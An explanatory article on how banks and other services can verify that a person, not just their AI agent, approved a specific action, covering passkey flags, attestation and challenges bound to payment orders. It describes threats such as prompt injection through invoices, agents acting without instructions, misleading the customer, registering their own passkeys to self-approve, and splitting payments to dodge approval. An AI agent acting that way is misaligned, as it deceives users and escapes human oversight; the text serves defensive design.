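# Proving that a human approved an action taken by an AI agent

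## What has to be shown when an agent acts for a person?

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that can act on other systems, for example by logging in to a website, placing an order, moving money or sending an email. People who give an agent a task usually also give it access to their accounts. The bank, shop or platform, which security engineers call the relying party, then receives a request that looks like one from its customer. Often the customer did want the action, but Bonk (2026) reported in *Unauthorized AI agents are reportedly already accessing US bank accounts* that, according to sources at several banks, agents had been acting independently of user instructions. Six days later, Collins (2026) reported in *Bank of America tells customers to stop sharing banking passwords* that the bank had warned customers who share their passwords with agents.

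A relying party that accepts agents may want evidence that the person approved the particular action, at least for important actions. Evidence that the agent held the person's credentials is much easier to get, but it doesn't prove that the person approved the action.

Suppose a customer has ordered leaflets. The printing firm emails an invoice, and the customer tells an agent to deal with it. The agent reads the invoice and asks to pay the firm 480 euros and email it a confirmation. The bank is the relying party for the payment, and the mail provider is for the email. The printing firm also relies on the result if it marks the bill as settled because a confirmation arrived. Each of them might later have to explain how it knew that the customer had agreed.

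### Why a valid login stops being evidence

For most of the web's history, a relying party such as a bank could treat a click as the customer's decision, because hardly anyone else could click. *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation (South, 2025), describes button presses and form submissions as a clear, auditable grant of intent. An agent works from vaguer instructions, such as "Deal with this invoice", which might come with a forwarded email or a photograph. It has to work out what the customer meant before it clicks anything, so the click the bank receives reflects the agent's interpretation of the instruction.

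A login does little to show that a person approved a later action. *Session Management*, part of the digital identity guidelines of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a session as a link between a service and the software a person is running. A shared secret, usually a browser cookie, maintains the link, and any program that can present the secret can continue the session. NIST does not count cookies as authenticators, which are things a person possesses and controls and uses to prove who they are, such as a password or a cryptographic device. It also forbids services to treat an access token, the credential that lets an application act on someone's behalf, as a sign on its own that the person is present, since the token may work long after the person has left.

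This weakness is older than agents. NIST's *Glossary* describes a bank customer who is logged in to the bank in one browser window, clicks a malicious link in an email, and unknowingly triggers a large transfer. The session was genuine, but the customer had not decided to make the transfer. The standard defence is to include in every form a value that the attacker's page cannot supply. This does not stop an agent working inside the customer's browser from making a transfer the customer never approved, because the agent loads the bank's real page, including that value, and presses the real button.

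South considers the actions of such a browser agent nearly impossible to tell from the user's own, and says that services often log an agent's calls exactly as they would log the person's. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) concludes similarly from five security incidents involving coding agents or developers' credentials that services cannot tell the agent from its human, and that nothing ties an action to whoever authorized it. The FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry body behind passkeys (key pairs, each tied to one service, that replace passwords), announced two strands of standards work on the problem in April, one on how agents authenticate and one on payments. The first gap listed in its *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* is the lack of a consistent way to verify user intent. Many of the alliance's members sell authentication products and benefit if this gap is large, but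 NIST, which sells no such products, has rules about sessions that also suggest the gap exists.

### Authentication, delegation and approval

Arguments about agents tend to run three different acts together.

Authentication connects a person to an account. NIST defines it as proving possession and control of the authenticators registered to that account. When the customer logs in, the bank learns whose account is in use at that moment.

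Delegation gives an agent limited authority of its own, such as permission to pay suppliers' invoices this month, up to 500 euros each. OAuth is the common standard for letting one application use an account at another, and *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) distinguishes delegation from impersonation. If A impersonates B, the recipient cannot tell A from B. If B delegates to A, A keeps a separate identity and the recipient understands that A represents B. The credential typically names both. An agent that uses the customer's banking password is impersonating the customer, whatever they agreed between them. *AI-Auth* (2026), an individual IETF draft rather than an adopted standard, uses delegation and keeps the user's context in the audit trail.

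Approval is a yes to one action: 480 euros, to this firm, now.

Good delegation makes the bank's log more accurate by letting it show that the agent made the payment for the customer, but it doesn't establish whether the customer chose that payment. Permissions are usually too coarse to show this, as *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) points out. A permission such as "email.send" doesn't specify the recipient, the task or any limits on the content. The agent can use the same token to confirm a payment to the printing firm or to email the customer's tax return to a stranger. Security researchers call the resulting failure a confused deputy, in which a program uses its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who has none.

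Ganesan's design separates delegation from approval in each signed request. One flag marks the action as within the agent's mandate, which is a signed statement of what the agent may do. Another marks the specific action as approved by a human, and it must come with that human's own signature. A 480-euro payment under the 500-euro limit could carry the mandate flag alone, and the bank would know it had no proof that a human had approved that payment. Ganesan has not built a full implementation, so the design draws the distinction clearly but provides no evidence about how well it works in use.

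Under the scheme in *Provable Authority* (2026), approving one payment above the agent's limit does not raise the limit, so the next payment has to meet the same bounds as before. Approval also cannot give the agent authority that the approver never had. If the leaflets belong to an employer and the employee may not spend the employer's money, even a flawless approval from the employee shows only that the employee wanted the payment made.

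In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, lifted an order that had kept Perplexity's shopping agent from buying on Amazon for its users. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*, the judges thought Amazon was unlikely to succeed in arguing that the tool had "accessed" its servers in breach of computer hacking laws. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, reports the court's reasoning that it is the user who accesses the site. The court let the ruling stand in September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The visit to the shop may therefore count as the user's under those laws, but whether the user chose the item the agent bought is a separate question of fact.

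### The parties, and how each can fail

*I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026), a study of approval steps that an agent cannot bypass, describes three parties: the human, the platform (the machine on which the agent runs) and the service. Everything the human sends to the service passes through the platform. It helps to count the agent and its machine separately, because an agent can go wrong even when its machine is working properly.

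The agent may misread 480 as 4,800. It may also follow instructions in the invoice as if they came from the customer, since the invoice is outside text that can contain such instructions. This attack is called prompt injection. Surapani and colleagues assume that language models are unreliable at determining what they are entitled to do, but not that they are malicious. A model's output should therefore be an input to the authorization decision and never the decision itself.

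Breckenridge and colleagues make a much harsher assumption, that the agent is an adversary with full control of the machine. They concede that this is strong, but point out that agents have already escaped from restricted environments and that language models can find unknown flaws in operating systems and browsers. If the assumption holds, the bank cannot trust anything from that machine, including what its screen displayed. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) apply this to keys, arguing that a passkey on the agent's own computer is something the person possesses but is not independent of the agent. Assuming a hostile agent with full control is probably too cautious for a small payment on an ordinary laptop, but it is useful for judging evidence because it shows which evidence would still be reliable if the machine were compromised.

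The person can fail too. Kodathala and colleagues consider an honest person who may not be paying attention. Breckenridge and colleagues also allow for a dishonest person, who lets the agent do the approving out of laziness or wants to be able to blame the agent for a loss later. If the customer may be dishonest, the relying party needs to be able to hold the customer to an approval, as well as protect the customer from the agent.

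In the same model, the relying party is honest and carries out exactly what the person approved. This assumption is reasonable for designing a protocol but harder to accept in a dispute over 480 euros, where the bank keeps the logs and may have to bear the loss.

Some designs add a trusted entity outside the agent's reach. Breckenridge and colleagues do not specify its form. It could be a separate device that the person carries, secure hardware attached to the computer, or even a bank branch where people deal face to face.

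### Hashes, signatures and challenges

Nearly all the mechanisms for proving approval use the same three pieces of cryptography.

A hash function turns any amount of data into a short string of fixed length. The widely used SHA-256, for example, always produces 256 bits. Changing the payment order from 480 euros to 4,800 produces a very different output. According to NIST, a good hash function makes it infeasible to work back from an output to an input that produces it, or to find two inputs with the same output. A hash can therefore stand in for the whole payment order, provided the whole order was hashed. If the software left out the firm's account number, a thief can change that number and the hash will still match.

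A public-key signature uses two related keys. The authenticator is the device or software that holds the person's private key and signs with it after a local check, and the bank has the public key. For a payment order *m* with hash *H(m)*, the authenticator computes a signature *s* = Sign(private key, *H(m)*). The bank then runs Verify(public key, *H(m)*, *s*), which succeeds only if *s* came from the matching private key and the same hash. The bank cannot produce the signature itself because it never has the private key. If the customer and bank instead shared one secret, either of them could have computed the code, so it could not settle a dispute between them. For that reason, NIST credits shared-secret codes with protecting data against alteration but not with non-repudiation, the property that a signer cannot credibly deny a signature.

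Signatures are also easy to copy, so someone who recorded yesterday's could send it again today. To prevent this, the relying party sends a challenge, a value it has never used before, and accepts only a signature that includes it. A valid answer shows that someone or something used the key after the challenge was sent. If the challenge is just a random number, the answer doesn't show the amount of the payment (480 euros) or who receives it (a printing firm). Tying the signature to the exact content of the payment requires another step, called binding.

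### The chain of claims

"A human approved this" sounds like a single fact. For the bank in the example it contains six:

1. The right key signed. The signature checks out against the public key that the bank holds for this customer.
2. Someone was at the device. A person did something physical, and no program set off the signature alone.
3. It was the account holder, and not a colleague, a child or a thief.
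4. The signature covers this action: 480 euros, to this account, once.
5. The person saw the action. The screen showed the same amount and payee that the signature covers.
6. The person understood the action and wanted it.

Each later section examines one or more of these links. The links are separate claims, each needing its own evidence, and a relying party can have excellent evidence for one and none for the next. For example, when a customer logs in with a fingerprint, the bank may have good reason to believe that the account holder was present, but no reason to believe that they agreed to a payment the agent made ten minutes later.

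Cryptographic verification can prove only which key was used, not who used it. NIST lists an attack in which malicious code on a computer lets a remote attacker use a connected authenticator without the owner's consent. The usual countermeasure is to require a physical step, such as pressing a button, which gives evidence that someone was present. Showing that this person was the account holder depends on a local check, such as a fingerprint or PIN, and on who else can pass it.

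For an approval to offer any protection, Kodathala and colleagues require that taking over the agent not be enough to produce it, and that it commit to exactly the action that then happens. A design can meet both conditions without proving that the person saw the action, because a passkey authenticator signs the challenge without displaying it, and the person sees whatever the web page shows. The researchers therefore say of their own system that anyone with the public key can verify that the customer's authenticator signed, but that this shows the customer saw the action only if the source of the page was honest. Breckenridge and colleagues make seeing part of their standard, holding a human responsible for a message only after that person has seen and approved it.

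Understanding is the hardest claim to get evidence for. One reason is approval fatigue, the tendency to approve without reading after many similar requests. But an attentive person can also make a mistake, because the information needed to judge an action may lie outside it, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) observes about agents' requests. Suppose the invoice is a forgery, with the printing firm's name above a criminal's account number. The customer sees the amount, name and account number displayed correctly and approves the payment, but the payment order has no field to show that the firm uses a different account.

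## What does a passkey check establish?

When a website asks a customer to confirm something with a passkey, the browser and the authenticator follow a standard called Web Authentication, or WebAuthn. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) finished the current version, Level 3, in August 2026. Browsers have supported the passkey behaviour it describes since 2024, according to PPC Land's *WebAuthn Level 3 lets one passkey cover at least five related domains* (2026).

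At the end of the procedure, the service receives a signed message called an assertion. The procedure gives much better evidence of the user's presence than of their consent, although the introduction to W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026) describes an assertion as proving "the presence and consent of the user" who registered the passkey. If it proved both, the bank in the leaflet example would need little else before paying the 480 euros.

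The customer must first register a passkey. The authenticator creates a key pair, and the browser passes the public key to the bank, which stores it with the customer's account. The authenticator may be part of a phone or laptop, a separate device such as a USB security key, or ordinary software. The standard also allows the private key to be stored on a remote server.

### From challenge to signature

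Suppose the agent has filled in the bank's payment form, and the bank wants a passkey check before it sends the money.

1. The bank's server generates a random challenge of at least 16 bytes and keeps a copy. The bank's web page hands the challenge to the browser, usually with a list of acceptable passkeys and an instruction about how thoroughly to check the user.
2. The browser writes a short text record called the client data. It contains the type of operation, the challenge, and the origin, which is the address of the site that made the request. The browser then computes the SHA-256 hash of this record.
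3. The browser sends the authenticator that hash and the bank's domain name. The authenticator looks for a passkey registered to that domain and waits for the person to touch it, enter a PIN or do whatever else it requires.
4. The authenticator assembles its own record, the authenticator data. This normally takes up 37 bytes: 32 for a hash of the bank's domain name, one for a set of flags, and four for a counter of how often the authenticator has signed.
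5. The authenticator joins the two pieces end to end and signs them: *s* = Sign(private key, authenticator data ‖ SHA-256(client data)). With no optional extras, the signature covers 69 bytes.
6. The browser returns the signature, the authenticator data and the full client data to the bank.

The bank then recomputes the hash and verifies the signature with the stored public key. It also has to check that the type is right, the challenge is the one it issued, the origin is its own site, and the domain hash matches. The type matters because the authenticator also signs data during registration, and without that field an attacker might pass off one kind of signature as the other.

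W3C publishes worked examples that developers can use to test their software. Decoded and with the challenge shortened, the client data in one of them reads:

`{"type":"webauthn.get","challenge":"OcDnUhQX…","origin":"https://example.org","crossOrigin":false}`

The last field means the request did not come from a page embedded in another site. No field contains an amount, a payee or a description of what the person is agreeing to.

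If every check succeeds, the bank has strong evidence that the registered key signed after the bank sent the challenge, and that a trustworthy browser was on the bank's own site at the time. Passkeys resist phishing because, even if a fake site looks like the bank's, the browser will record the fake site's address and the authenticator will not find a passkey for it. An agent working in the customer's browser passes the origin check because it uses the bank's real page. W3C warns that malicious code running on the service's own pages can undo any of the guarantees.

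### The two flags about the person

Everything the bank learns about the human comes from two bits in the flags byte.

The first bit is user presence. W3C defines the test as one in which the user "interacts with an authenticator by (typically) simply touching it", with a yes-or-no result. The definition explicitly excludes recognising a fingerprint or asking for a PIN. The second bit is user verification, in which an authenticator "locally authorizes" the use of a key, for example with a PIN, a password or a fingerprint. It is meant to distinguish individual users. In a draft of Level 3, W3C (2025) instructs authenticators to set each bit if and only if they performed the corresponding test. A single gesture, such as putting a finger on a fingerprint reader, can satisfy both tests.

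Two more bits describe the passkey rather than the person. One means that the passkey is eligible for backup, so it may be copied to other devices, and the other means that a backup currently exists. MDN's *Authenticator data*, a reference page for web developers, gives the positions, counting from zero at the right: presence is bit 0, verification bit 2, backup eligibility bit 3 and backup state bit 4. Their values are therefore 1, 4, 8 and 16, and adding up the ones that are set gives the byte. Programmers write it in base 16, with the prefix 0x. These four values all appear in W3C's examples:

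| Flags byte | Binary | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0x01 | 00000001 | Presence only |
| 0x05 | 00000101 | Presence and verification |
| 0x19 | 00011001 | Presence only; the passkey can be backed up and is |
| 0x1D | 00011101 | Presence and verification; the passkey can be backed up and is |

The difference between 0x01 and 0x05 matters most to the bank. A value of 0x01 means that someone touched the authenticator, and 0x05 means that they also passed its local test, such as a PIN or fingerprint check.

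### Asking for verification and getting it

A service marks user verification as "required", "preferred" or "discouraged". If it is "required", the operation should fail when the authenticator cannot verify the user. If it is "preferred", the browser and authenticator should verify the user if they can, but the operation goes ahead either way. If it is "discouraged", the user should preferably not be asked for a PIN or fingerprint.

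"Preferred" is the default, so a developer who never thinks about the setting will accept assertions backed only by a touch. That may be sensible for a second step after a password, where the touch only has to show that someone has the security key. But a touch is weak evidence that a person approved a payment an agent prepared in an already open session.

Requesting "required" user verification isn't enough either, because the request travels through the customer's browser. An agent or malware that controls the page could change "required" to "discouraged" before the request reaches the authenticator. The authenticator would then ask for a touch, set the flags byte to 0x01 and produce a valid signature. The client data would look normal because it has no field for the verification setting, so the only sign of the change would be the missing verification flag.

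For this reason, the bank's server has to check the verification flag itself. The flag is inside the signed data, so nobody can change 0x01 to 0x05 on the way back without breaking the signature. W3C tells services to check this flag whenever they required verification, and to check the presence flag on every assertion.

W3C forbids services to count the verification flag as an authentication factor the first time a passkey sets it. If the customer registered a security key by touch alone, the bank has no reason yet to trust a PIN that later appears on it, because someone who found the key might have set that PIN. W3C also recommends that services ask for another, equally strong check before they start relying on the flag.

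### What the flags leave open

Even with both flags set, the bank knows less about the person than it might seem.

Touching a security key does not identify the person who touched it, and even the owner can touch it for the wrong reason. In its discussion of authenticators that can be used remotely, W3C notes that attackers can trick people into authorising a malicious request even when the authenticator tests for presence.

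User verification narrows down who used the passkey, but only to the people who can pass the device's local test. Couples share PINs, and many phones let several people enrol a fingerprint. In its standard, W3C treats everyone who shares an authenticator as the same "user", and notes that this might not always be the same natural person. Two verified assertions from one passkey are therefore evidence that the same user made both, but that user could be a married couple. Verification also doesn't establish who the user is. The bank connects the passkey to a named customer through whatever identity checks it made when the account was opened and the passkey registered.

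The test also happens entirely on the customer's side. The bank never receives the fingerprint or the PIN, only the bit meaning that the check succeeded. This protects privacy, because a thief who breaks into the bank cannot steal customers' fingerprints there. But the bank cannot repeat the test, and the bit doesn't distinguish a careful fingerprint match from a four-digit PIN shared by a whole office.

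All of this assumes that the authenticator sets the flags accurately, but software can set them with no person present. W3C's standard defines "virtual authenticators" so that developers can test passkey logins without someone pressing a button each time. A program can create one through WebDriver, an interface for controlling browsers. One setting determines whether the virtual authenticator always gets the user's consent, and it is on by default. Another makes verification always succeed. With both on, the virtual authenticator produces a valid assertion with the flags byte 0x05.

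An agent can't use a virtual authenticator to sign with the customer's existing passkey, because the authenticator doesn't contain that private key. The agent would first have to register a new passkey with the bank. If it is already logged in, it might be able to do this in the account settings, provided the bank requires no further authentication. It could then approve its own payments, and each assertion would look like the customer's. A bank that wants evidence of a human therefore has to be as strict about adding passkeys as about using them, and probably stricter.

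### What attestation adds

The standard addresses fake authenticators with attestation, a manufacturer-backed statement about which device or software holds a key and under what rules the key can be used.

In the most common arrangement, the manufacturer puts a second private key, the attestation key, into each authenticator at the factory. When the customer registers a passkey, the authenticator uses the attestation key to sign the new public key together with an identifier for its make and model. It also supplies a certificate that leads back to the manufacturer. The bank verifies the signature, checks the certificate against its list of trusted manufacturers, and looks up the model's properties, for instance in a directory that the FIDO Alliance runs. The bank can't rely on the model identifier alone, because any software can copy it.

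A bank that accepts the attestation has a reason to believe the flags. If the bank knows that the passkey is in a security key that sets the verification flag only after checking a PIN inside the device, then 0x05 means that somebody entered the PIN. Without attestation, 0x05 means only that unknown hardware or software set two bits. The software authenticator from the last example could still sign an attestation statement with the new passkey itself, but W3C treats this "self attestation" as giving no information about where the passkey came from.

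Attestation doesn't identify the owner. Authenticators of the same model often share one attestation key, which makes it harder for services to use the certificate to track a person from site to site. Attestation also doesn't prove that the passkey is in the device the customer meant to register. An attacker who controls the web page during registration could substitute a passkey from a different authenticator, possibly a genuine one of the same model. The customer's own passkey would then fail the next time they tried to use it without the attacker interfering. That might expose the attack, but the bank would already have accepted the wrong key by then.

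Microsoft says that Entra ID, its login service for organisations, checks attestation only when a user registers a passkey. For later assertions, the service relies on the result of that check. This works well if the private key can never leave the device that created it.

### Synchronised and device-bound passkeys

Many passkeys are synchronised, meaning they are copied to the customer's other devices, usually through an online account. Someone who loses a phone can then still log in from a laptop. A device-bound passkey stays in the authenticator that created it.

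Synchronised passkeys are much more convenient than older sign-in methods. Microsoft (2026) reports that 99% of users successfully register one, based on hundreds of millions of consumer accounts. It also reports that signing in with one takes 3 seconds, compared with 69 for a password and a traditional second step, and succeeds 95% of the time, compared with 30% for older methods. These are the company's own figures for a product it promotes, and they describe logins rather than payment approvals, but the differences are so large that a service would need a good reason to refuse synchronised passkeys. Help Net Security's *Microsoft Entra ID will auto-enable passkey profiles, synced passkeys* reports that Microsoft began adding them to Entra in March 2026, with a setting that lets administrators choose which type of passkey each group of users may register.

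Microsoft states in its instructions for Entra administrators that synchronised passkeys don't support attestation, so an organisation that enforces attestation cannot offer them. The two fit together badly because a manufacturer can vouch for the device that created a key, but the key may later be used on a different device with a different way of checking the user. Other providers might find a way round this, for example by having the synchronisation service vouch for all its devices, but a bank that relied on Microsoft's system today would have to choose between attestation and synchronisation.

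The backup flags alone don't prove that a passkey is device-bound. The authenticator sets the eligibility flag when it creates the passkey and must never change it, but an untrustworthy authenticator can leave the flag unset on a passkey that can be synchronised. A bank that accepts only passkeys without the flag could therefore still accept a synchronised one. Yubico, which makes security keys, cautions developers that the flag is only a hint unless a trusted attestation supports it. Microsoft similarly warns that without enforced attestation, Entra cannot guarantee whether a passkey is synchronised or who made the authenticator.

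The flags are more useful for helping customers who lose their devices, and seem to have been designed for that. For example, W3C suggests that a service could prompt customers whose passkey cannot be backed up to register a second authenticator, or invite customers to drop their password once their passkey is backed up.

The signature counter doesn't help much to detect copied keys either. It rises with each use, so if a bank receives a number no higher than the last one, a second copy of the authenticator may exist. W3C calls this a signal, not proof, because a malfunction or messages arriving out of order can have the same effect. Authenticators may also keep the counter always at zero, and then the bank learns nothing from it.

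With a synchronised passkey, the evidence that the account holder was present depends partly on who can get into the synchronisation account and add a device, which the bank cannot see. Synchronised passkeys still have some value as evidence, because an attacker has to get hold of the key or a device that contains it, which is much harder than stealing a password. That may well be enough for a 480-euro invoice. Microsoft advises organisations to consider device-bound passkeys for administrators and other highly privileged users.

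### The authenticator does not display what it signs

The bank has no evidence that the passkey's owner knew about the payment, even if it requires verification, checks the flag, and accepts only an attested, device-bound passkey that belongs to one careful person.

W3C's standard defines user consent as agreement with what the user is being asked, including "reading and understanding prompts", but the authenticator tests for a touch or a PIN, not for reading or understanding. The standard also describes an assertion as the authenticator's statement that the user consented to a specific transaction, such as a login or a purchase. It mentions the prompt shown to the user as something the client data might include, but none of the client data fields that Level 3 defines contains a prompt.

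The authenticator normally receives a hash of the client data instead of the data itself, so it could not show the person the transaction. W3C deliberately kept the data that authenticators handle small and simple, because some are tiny devices with slow connections and no screen. The authenticator therefore signs the hash without reading the challenge. Any prompt comes from the authenticator if it has a display, and otherwise from the browser. In the standard's example of a login, the prompt lists the accounts the person can choose from, with some information about the site making the request.

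That is about all a person needs to know for a login, but it doesn't include the details of a payment. A bank can put a hash of the payment order into the challenge, which ties the signature to that order, but the person will see the same prompt. A proposed extension described on self-issued.info (2026), the blog of a contributor to the standard, would let a separate key linked to the passkey sign arbitrary data. The person would still depend on some screen to find out what the key was signing.

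Suppose the agent misreads the invoice and enters 4,800 euros instead of 480, or tells the customer that the bank only wants to confirm the login. The customer sees a genuine request to use the passkey for the bank's site and puts a finger on the reader. The bank receives a valid signature with the flags byte 0x05, as it would have for the correct amount.

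## How is an approval tied to one exact action?

The bank binds an approval to a payment by building the passkey challenge from the payment order instead of using only a random number. The signature is then valid only for that order. This works with the passkeys and browsers the bank's customers already have.

Kodathala and colleagues built and tested a system of this kind called ASU (Agent Step-Up). It is a gateway, a server between the agent and the services it uses, and it runs on a machine the agent cannot control. They describe their contribution as the attacks and measurements around the idea, which they do not claim to have invented. In the leaflet example, the bank's own server can do the gateway's job.

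### One way to write the order

The bank has to compute the hash over exactly the same bytes every time, but software can write one payment order in many ways. One program puts the amount before the payee and another puts it after, or writes 480 as 480.0. A person would read these as the same order, yet each version has a different hash. The bank therefore converts the order to a canonical form, a single permitted way of writing it. For JSON, the text format that most web services use, a published standard called RFC 8785 sorts the fields by name, removes optional spaces and fixes how numbers look. The order might then read:

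`{"action":"pay","amount":"480.00","currency":"EUR","payee_account":"…","reference":"…"}`

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit also hashes a canonical form, but Kodathala and colleagues found that it departs slightly from the standard by writing decimal numbers the way Python does. For three of the five numbers they tried, a checker written in another language would compute a different hash and reject a valid approval. This is inconvenient but not a security hole.

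The canonical form also has to be complete. ASU defines a fixed list of fields for each kind of action and rejects any request with a field not on the list. It allows only one amount per action, so an agent cannot add a second, negative amount to make the total look small. For the confirmation email, the form has to include blind-copy recipients as well as the visible address.

### Building the challenge

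With the order in canonical form, which we can call *m*, the approval goes as follows:

1. The bank computes the order's hash, *h* = H(*m*), and stores *m*.
2. It gives the request an identifier *id*, a nonce *n* (a random value that it uses only once) and an expiry time *e*.
3. It computes the challenge *c* = H(*id*, *n*, *e*, *h*), with the four values written as labelled fields, again in canonical form.
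4. The customer's device shows the order, and the passkey signs the authenticator data and the hash of the client data, which now contains *c*.
5. The bank makes the usual passkey checks, confirms that the client data contains the same *c*, and checks that *e* has not passed and that nobody has used *id* before.
6. It marks *id* as used and executes the stored *m*.

ASU differs slightly, in that the expiry time is part of the description of the action and so is already inside *h*.

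Yubico's *Using WebAuthn for Signing* describes a simpler method, which replaces the random challenge with the hash of the file to be signed. That may be fine for a document somebody signs once, but if the printing firm sends an identical bill next month, the order could have the same hash, and last month's signature would be valid for it. The nonce prevents this and keeps the challenge unpredictable. The expiry time stops the agent from saving an approval and using it weeks later, when the customer may have paid the bill some other way.

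The values in step 3 need labels because they can be ambiguous when joined without them. For example, identifier 12 followed by nonce 3 gives the same string, 123, as identifier 1 followed by nonce 23.

Now suppose the agent, or someone who has taken it over, wants to use the approval for *m′*, which is identical to *m* except that the amount is 4,800 euros:

- *m′* ≠ *m*, so *h′* = H(*m′*) ≠ *h*
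- *h′* ≠ *h*, so *c′* = H(*id*, *n*, *e*, *h′*) ≠ *c*

The bank computes *c′* for the new order, finds *c* in the signed client data, and refuses the order. If the attacker edits the client data to contain *c′*, the signature no longer verifies. The same happens if the attacker changes the payee's account instead of the amount. The attacker would need either a new signature from the customer's authenticator or two orders with the same hash, which nobody knows how to find for SHA-256.

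### Executing the stored order once

This protection would still fail if a bank checked the approval against one order and then executed another. ASU prevents this by storing the order at the gateway when the agent first asks for the payment. The agent gets back only an identifier, and when it returns after the approval, the gateway executes the stored order. If the agent sends the details again and they differ, the gateway reports a mismatch and does not execute the order.

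The gateway also has to change the approval's status from approved to used in one indivisible step. Otherwise, if two requests arrive at the same moment, the gateway might treat the approval as unused for both, and the printing firm would be paid twice.

The confirmation email is harder to tie to an approval because a different company sends it. ASU can issue a short-lived signed token that contains the action's hash, the service it is for, an expiry time and a unique number. The mail provider checks that the email matches the hash and refuses the token if the number has already been used.

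A name can also come to refer to something else after the approval. If the customer approves a payment to a saved contact called "printer", somebody could change the account number stored under that name before the bank pays. The canonical form should therefore contain the account number itself.

Customers who don't want to approve every bill can tick a box to allow similar actions. ASU then creates a small mandate and includes its hash in the signed challenge. The mandate fixes the recipient, caps the amount, and expires after a set time or number of uses. An agent could try to avoid approval by splitting one large payment into several small ones. To catch this, the default settings require a new approval once a user's actions exceed five, or total more than 200 dollars, within ten minutes.

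### Dynamic linking in European payment law

European payment rules have for years required a form of binding called dynamic linking. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2017) gives the higher risk of fraud in remote electronic payments as the reason. Article 5 requires the payment provider to make the payer aware of the amount and the payee, generate an authentication code specific to both, and accept only a code that corresponds to the original amount and payee. Any change to either invalidates the code. The United Kingdom has kept this article in its own law as part of *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*.

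These duties cover both what the customer sees and what the code commits to. A bank that hashed the order correctly but showed only "Confirm with your passkey" would meet half of them. According to the European Banking Authority (EBA), the duties apply to remote electronic payments.

The European Commission left the choice of technology open, so the rules accept both one-time passwords and digital signatures if they meet the security requirements. A one-time password can be tied to a payment of 480 euros to the printing firm, but if it comes from a shared secret, it can't prove to an outsider who approved the payment.

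Sometimes nobody knows the final amount when the customer approves, for example when an agent orders groceries priced by weight. The code must then be specific to the maximum amount the customer agreed to. The same approach works with a signed challenge if the canonical form has a field for the maximum and the bank checks the final amount against it.

For agents, the main weakness is that the law covers only two facts about a payment, the amount and the payee. An agent that buys the wrong leaflets from the right firm at the right price still passes the check. The regulation also allows exemptions, including for small online purchases, some recurring payments and transactions that the bank's risk analysis rates as safe, so some payments by agents may need no code. The method also doesn't work for emails, which have no amount or payee to link.

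The EU is replacing its payment law. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that the Council, which represents the member states, adopted the two successor texts by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October 2026.

### Carrying the request to a second device

The bank may not want to show the order in a browser that the agent controls. Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), a 2021 OpenID Foundation standard, lets the bank ask for approval on another device. The application that wants permission, here the agent's server, contacts the bank's authorization server directly instead of through the browser (hence "backchannel") and names the customer. The bank returns a request identifier and sends a prompt to the customer's phone. If the customer approves, the application receives an access token.

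CIBA alone carries little about the action beyond a short message for the customer to read. Rich authorization requests, a 2023 extension of OAuth, add the detail. The application sends a JSON object with a type and the fields that type needs, instead of asking for a broad permission such as "payments". For a payment, the fields might be the amount, currency, payee and account. The bank can then show the customer "480 euros to the printing firm" on their phone and record the same fields with the token.

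Kodathala and colleagues report that companies already use the combination to get approval for individual actions by agents, but see two weaknesses. First, the customer does not sign the details. The application gets a bearer token, which works for whoever holds it, and an outsider who wants to know what the customer approved has to trust the bank's log. Second, the details come from the application requesting approval. If the payment arrives later in a separate message, the bank has to compare it with the approved details, or the agent could get approval for 480 euros and then request 4,800. A bank could address both weaknesses by hashing the details into a passkey challenge on the phone and making the payment only from the details it stored.

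### A login key or a separate signing key

Putting a hash in the challenge uses a login key for a purpose its designers did not mainly intend. The alternative is a second key used only for signing. Lundberg, an engineer at Yubico, proposed adding this to WebAuthn in May 2024, and Yubico released an early version in July 2026 with firmware 5.8 for its YubiKey security keys.

| | Hash in the login challenge | Separate signing key |
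|---|---|---|
| What the signature covers | Authenticator data and a hash of the client data, which contains the challenge | Exactly the bytes supplied |
| Who can check it | Anyone with WebAuthn software and all the intermediate data | Anyone with ordinary signature software |
| Evidence of a touch or PIN | Flags inside every signature | A policy fixed when the key is created, which attestation can confirm |
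| Where it works | Existing passkeys and browsers | Security keys with a preview feature |

The key has to be separate from the login key to prevent phishing. If a login key signed any bytes a website supplied, a malicious site could supply bytes that look like a login to the customer's bank, and the signature would let the attacker in. *Add "sign" extension* (Lundberg, 2024) explains that with a second key, nobody can use such bytes to get around the rule that a passkey works only for its own domain.

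A plain signature is easier to use outside the web. Delitz (2026) points out in *Passkey Signing* that a PDF viewer or an auditor's tool cannot read a passkey assertion, even one with the document's hash in the challenge. With the new extension, the customer could sign the payment order itself, and the printing firm's accountant could check the signature without knowing anything about passkeys.

However, the plain signature contains no origin, challenge or flags, so the bank has to put the identifier, nonce and expiry time into the order before the customer signs it. The bank also has to rely on the attestation from when the key was created to know that each signature needed a touch or a PIN. For a bank that only wants to protect itself from a misbehaving agent, putting the hash in the challenge seems the better choice today.

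Yubico's *Beyond the login* promotes the feature for agents and gives the example of requiring a touch before an automated workflow changes a production database. The company calls this "verified human intent", which is too strong. A YubiKey has no screen, so a touch shows only that somebody agreed to sign something.

The extension is still far from general use. Yubico's *Signing Extension Preview* warns developers not to use it in production, because the algorithm and its identifier will change. According to Delitz, no stable browser supported the extension as of September 2026, and neither did the authenticators built into phones and laptops, where most people keep their passkeys. A fifth draft was in preparation.

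WebAuthn Level 3 does not include the extension. W3C's *Proposed Web Authentication Working Group Charter* (2026) includes signing with separate keys in the plans for Level 4 and mentions agentic AI as a use. W3C expected to complete Level 4 in the last quarter of 2028, but had not published a first draft when it wrote the charter.

### What agent software does with an approval

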